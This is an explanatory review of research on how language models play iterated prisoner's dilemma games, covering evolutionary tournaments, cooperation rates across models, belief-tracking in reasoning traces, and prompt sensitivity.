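Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, put language models into seven evolutionary tournaments. Six began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two models, one from Google and one from OpenAI. These models were either an older pair, gemini-1.5-flash and gpt-3.5-turbo, or a newer pair, gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-4o-mini. The seventh tournament had four copies each of gemini-2.5-flash, gpt-4o-mini, Anthropic's claude-3-haiku, Random and a "Bayesian" strategy.

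After each round, a match ended with a probability of 10%, 25% or 75%, and the prompt included this probability. No match lasted more than 30 rounds. Each tournament had five phases, and between phases an entrant's number of copies changed according to the square of its score relative to the average. The table shows how many copies of each entrant remained in the last phase.

| Tournament | Google | OpenAI | Bayesian | Most common other entrant |
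|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | 2 | 2 | 3 | Pavlov, 6 |
| Older models, 25% | 2 | 2 | 2 | Tit for Tat, 3 |
| Newer models, 10% | 2 | 3 | 7 | several with 2 |
| Newer models, 25% | 2 | 2 | 2 | all with 2 |
| Newer models, 75% | 16 | 0 | 0 | suspicious Tit for Tat, 8 |
| Newer models, 10%, Random put back each phase | 3 | 2 | 4 | generous Tit for Tat, 4 |
| Three models, 10% | 6 | 3 | 6 | claude-3-haiku, 5 |

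The Bayesian entrant assigns probabilities to four hypotheses about its opponent (Tit for Tat, Grim, CooperateBot and DefectBot), updates them after each move, and plays the best response to the most likely one. It came first or joint first in three tournaments. CooperateBot and DefectBot played in none of them, so a rough guess at the opponent's type was evidently good enough against most of this field.

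When matches had a 75% chance of stopping after each round, gpt-4o-mini died out by the third phase. The chance of another round was ¼, well below the ½ needed for cooperating with Grim to score better than defecting. Gemini-2.5-flash adjusted to this, cooperating in 2% of its moves compared with 85% in the tournament with a 10% chance of stopping. The tournament had no CooperateBot, but gpt-4o-mini played almost like one, cooperating in 96% of its moves.

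Over that tournament, the two models had nearly the same average score, 2.21 points a move for Google's and 2.17 for OpenAI's. Google's model did very well while there were cooperators to exploit. After they disappeared, it mostly played other defectors and scored 1 point a move, which lowered its average but didn't threaten its survival.

Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret the unchanged population in one of the 25% tournaments as a balance between cooperation and exploitation. Rounding may be a simpler explanation. An entrant with two copies gains a third copy only if it scores about 12% above the average, and loses one only if it scores more than 13% below, so smaller differences don't change its number of copies. Each tournament also ran only once, so a lead of one or two copies means little.

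A strategy called Prober lost copies in five of the six tournaments it entered. This isn't evidence against probing, because Prober does roughly the opposite of the prober described earlier. After its test defection, it defects forever against opponents that retaliate and plays Tit for Tat with those that don't. It therefore gives up cooperation with Tit for Tat and never exploits a CooperateBot.

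### What separates one model from another

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) makes a broader comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Ten of the games test cooperation, and four of those are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The thirteen fixed opponents for the cooperation games include CooperateBot, DefectBot, Random, Tit for Tat, Grim and Pavlov. Each prisoner's dilemma match lasts ten rounds, a length stated in the prompt.

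The models scored similarly on coordinating with a partner (standard deviation 6% of the mean) and on strategic depth, or reasoning several steps ahead (11%). But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Affonso describes this as a 48-fold difference, but the two models didn't face the same opponents. GPT-5 Nano also played against other language models, while Claude Opus 4.6 met only fixed strategies. Nine of the larger models met only fixed strategies, so comparing them with one another is fairer:

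| Model | Cooperation rate | After opponent cooperates | After opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 90.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
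| GPT-5.3 | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |

The highest cooperation rate is about three times the lowest. All nine models nearly always punish a defection, but they differ mainly in how reliably they return cooperation. GPT-5 Nano cooperated just 2.1% of the time after an opponent had cooperated, so its low rate isn't only a result of its opponents.

The models also differed in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54% in round 9 to zero in round 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting in a known last round earns more against every fixed opponent, so Gemini 3 Pro made the better choice for scoring points.

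Affonso concludes that a model's developer is the best predictor of how much it cooperates. This fits the four larger Claude models, but cooperation rates range from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's eight models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's six. The rate more than doubled from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4 and fell by 20 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so one version's results don't reliably predict the next version's. The results are also imprecise for nine of the models, which played each opponent only once in each game.

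### From identifying CooperateBot to defecting

Scores alone don't explain why a model defects. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Rajarshi Das, Parijat Dube and a co-author, 2026) looks for the reason in what a model writes before it moves. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model whose internal workings anyone can inspect, played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five opponents: CooperateBot, DefectBot, Random, Tit for Tat and Grim. The prompt included the last ten rounds but not the name of the game, a description of the opponent or the length of the match.

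Das and colleagues split the model's reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they asked the model two multiple-choice questions, one about the opponent's type and one about its own next move, and recorded the probability of each answer. They treat the probabilities for the opponent's type as the model's belief about its opponent.

In round 14 of one game against CooperateBot, the model's belief that its opponent always cooperates began to rise around the eleventh sentence of its reasoning, where it noted the opponent's run of cooperation. The belief wavered while the model reread the record, then settled around the 34th sentence. The model's probability of defecting rose sharply within about five more sentences.

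For all five opponents, changes in the model's belief about the opponent predicted later changes in its intended move better than changes in the move predicted later changes in belief. The difference was largest for CooperateBot. The model's belief about CooperateBot typically settled 40% of the way through its reasoning, while its choice of move settled only at the very end. In early rounds the model sometimes misidentified CooperateBot and cooperated. By rounds 11 to 20 it generally identified CooperateBot correctly, and it kept defecting for the rest of the game.

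Within one round, the model reasons that its opponent is CooperateBot and then defects. Over a whole match, it has to defect before it can know this, because only a defection can reveal a CooperateBot. In one game, the model cooperated with CooperateBot for seven rounds and defected for the other 23. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that earns 136 points out of a possible 150. Against Grim, the same moves would have earned 48 points, while steady cooperation would have earned 90.

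The model had more trouble with Tit for Tat, misidentifying it in almost half the rounds. In 94.6% of those cases, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. This mistake can persist because, after ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible record is the same as it would be against DefectBot. A model that thinks it is facing DefectBot has no reason to try cooperating, which would reveal the error.

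The model identified Random even less accurately (26%), yet at the end of its reasoning it gave the best move an average probability of 87%. Defecting is the best reply to both Random and DefectBot, so confusing the two doesn't change the best move. A good score against naive opponents is therefore weak evidence that a model has identified its opponent.

### The same model with a different prompt

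Ye and colleagues kept the game and the opponents the same and varied the prompt. Every version told the model, in a plain paragraph, a descriptive list or a table, that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff. They also tried neutral, moralised and risk-focused descriptions of the game, and different ways of presenting the record of earlier rounds. They ran each condition 30 times.

The same four authors had already published *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), which describes the same game, models and number of runs. Its main result is a 76-point change in GPT-5.2's cooperation rate, and the later paper reports 75.2. The two papers are best counted as one study.

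When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain paragraph and 23.0% with the descriptive list. This drop lowered their average payoff by 1.48 points a round. Against the four fixed opponents, the same change of format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27.1 percentage points.

For matches between two copies, the table shows the largest difference each kind of change made to cooperation, in percentage points. The brackets show the largest difference in points per round.

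| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 (1.48) | 77.7 (1.49) | 36.0 (0.79) | 7.7 (0.14) |
| Description of the game | 19.3 (0.42) | 3.3 (0.09) | 9.0 (0.19) | 8.8 (0.15) |
| Format of the record | 6.2 (0.10) | 2.7 (0.05) | 13.8 (0.29) | 1.0 (0.01) |

The format of the record had a statistically significant effect only on GPT-5.2, while the description of the game had a significant effect on every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash.

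For three of the four models, switching from the paragraph to the descriptive list had a larger effect when the model played a copy of itself than when it played fixed opponents. A likely reason is that a copy can retaliate, so one extra defection leads to more, whereas three of the four fixed opponents don't respond to the model's moves. Testing mostly against such opponents can therefore hide how much a model's behaviour depends on wording. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception, as the switch had a larger effect against the fixed opponents.

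Even a shift of 27 points is slightly larger than the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 in Affonso's comparison. The two figures come from different sets of games, but they suggest that a ranking of models could change with the prompt. Affonso planned to vary the cover story, goals and personality in the prompts but didn't do so on a large scale.

### Do the models recognise their opponents?

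Tit for Tat, Grim and Pavlov appear in many books and articles, and much of this writing is probably in the models' training data. A model might therefore score well by recalling how to play against a famous strategy, much as the lookup table did well against opponents it was trained on.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory can't account for their results. They point out that matches ended at random, some opponents randomised their moves, matches between language models were new, and models that had presumably been trained on the same literature played very differently. These are good reasons to doubt that a model was reciting a stored sequence of moves, but it could still have been recalling general advice. In the 75% tournament, Google's model once miscalculated the expected length of the match as 4 rounds instead of 1.33, then explained its cooperation by listing Tit for Tat's well-known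 virtues, which was sound advice for longer matches but wrong for that one.

Hiding the names may not prevent recall. Affonso labelled the moves with arbitrary letters such as J and F, but GPT-5 Nano still justified its choice by calling defection the dominant strategy. Adding opponents that no one has written about, such as strategies drawn at random from Mathieu and Delahaye's complete classes, would be a better check. If a model did much worse against them than against equally simple famous strategies, its better results against the famous ones would probably be due to recall.

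Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, gave language models a prompt that names the game. They report that the models did as well as or better than the best of 240 classic strategies, in matches of 50 rounds or with a 5% chance of stopping after each round. This is weak evidence of skill, because they measure performance partly by wins, which favours strategies like DefectBot, and their comparison with people had only ten participants. They also contradict themselves about whether models adapt faster than people. One set of results gives a cooperation rate of 81% and an average of 4.25 points per round, but a player who cooperates that often can't average more than about 3.4 over the same rounds.

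### Short matches and trusting opponents

Matches of 10 to 50 rounds leave less time to profit from a test defection. In a match of n rounds, the prober scores 2n − 2 points more than Tit for Tat would against CooperateBot, 1 point less against Tit for Tat, and 2n − 2 points less against Grim.

| Rounds | Gain against CooperateBot | Loss against Grim | Chance of CooperateBot needed if the alternative is Tit for Tat |
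|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 18 | 5.3% |
| 30 | 58 | 58 | 1.7% |
| 50 | 98 | 98 | 1.0% |

A simple probe can raise a strategy's score even in a ten-round match, though matches that short rule out slower investigation, such as Prober 4's twenty-move opening. The mix of opponents matters more to a simple probe than the length of the match. Affonso's thirteen opponents include one CooperateBot and one Grim, so the prober loses against Grim what it gains against CooperateBot.

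The larger Claude models in Affonso's study cooperated with CooperateBot in every round, earning 30 points in a match where constant defection would have earned 50. Cooperating for the first nine rounds could have been sensible caution, since the opponent might have been Grim. But caution doesn't explain cooperating in the tenth round, which was known to be the last, because no retaliation could follow and defecting would have earned 2 more points. Affonso suggests that these models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but adds that they may not have applied the reasoning about the last round.

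Researchers disagree about whether exploiting a trusting player is a merit, so they would grade this behaviour in language models differently. Das and colleagues count defection as the correct move against CooperateBot, so they would count ten rounds of cooperation as ten mistakes. Affonso regards models that cooperate reliably as better partners.

How to interpret a model's play also depends on its instructions. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models to maximise their total score, so a model that never exploited an obvious CooperateBot would have failed to do what they asked. Affonso's prompts gave only the rules, the record of play and a request for a move. A model that cooperates with CooperateBot under such a prompt may be bad at maximising points or may not be trying to maximise them.
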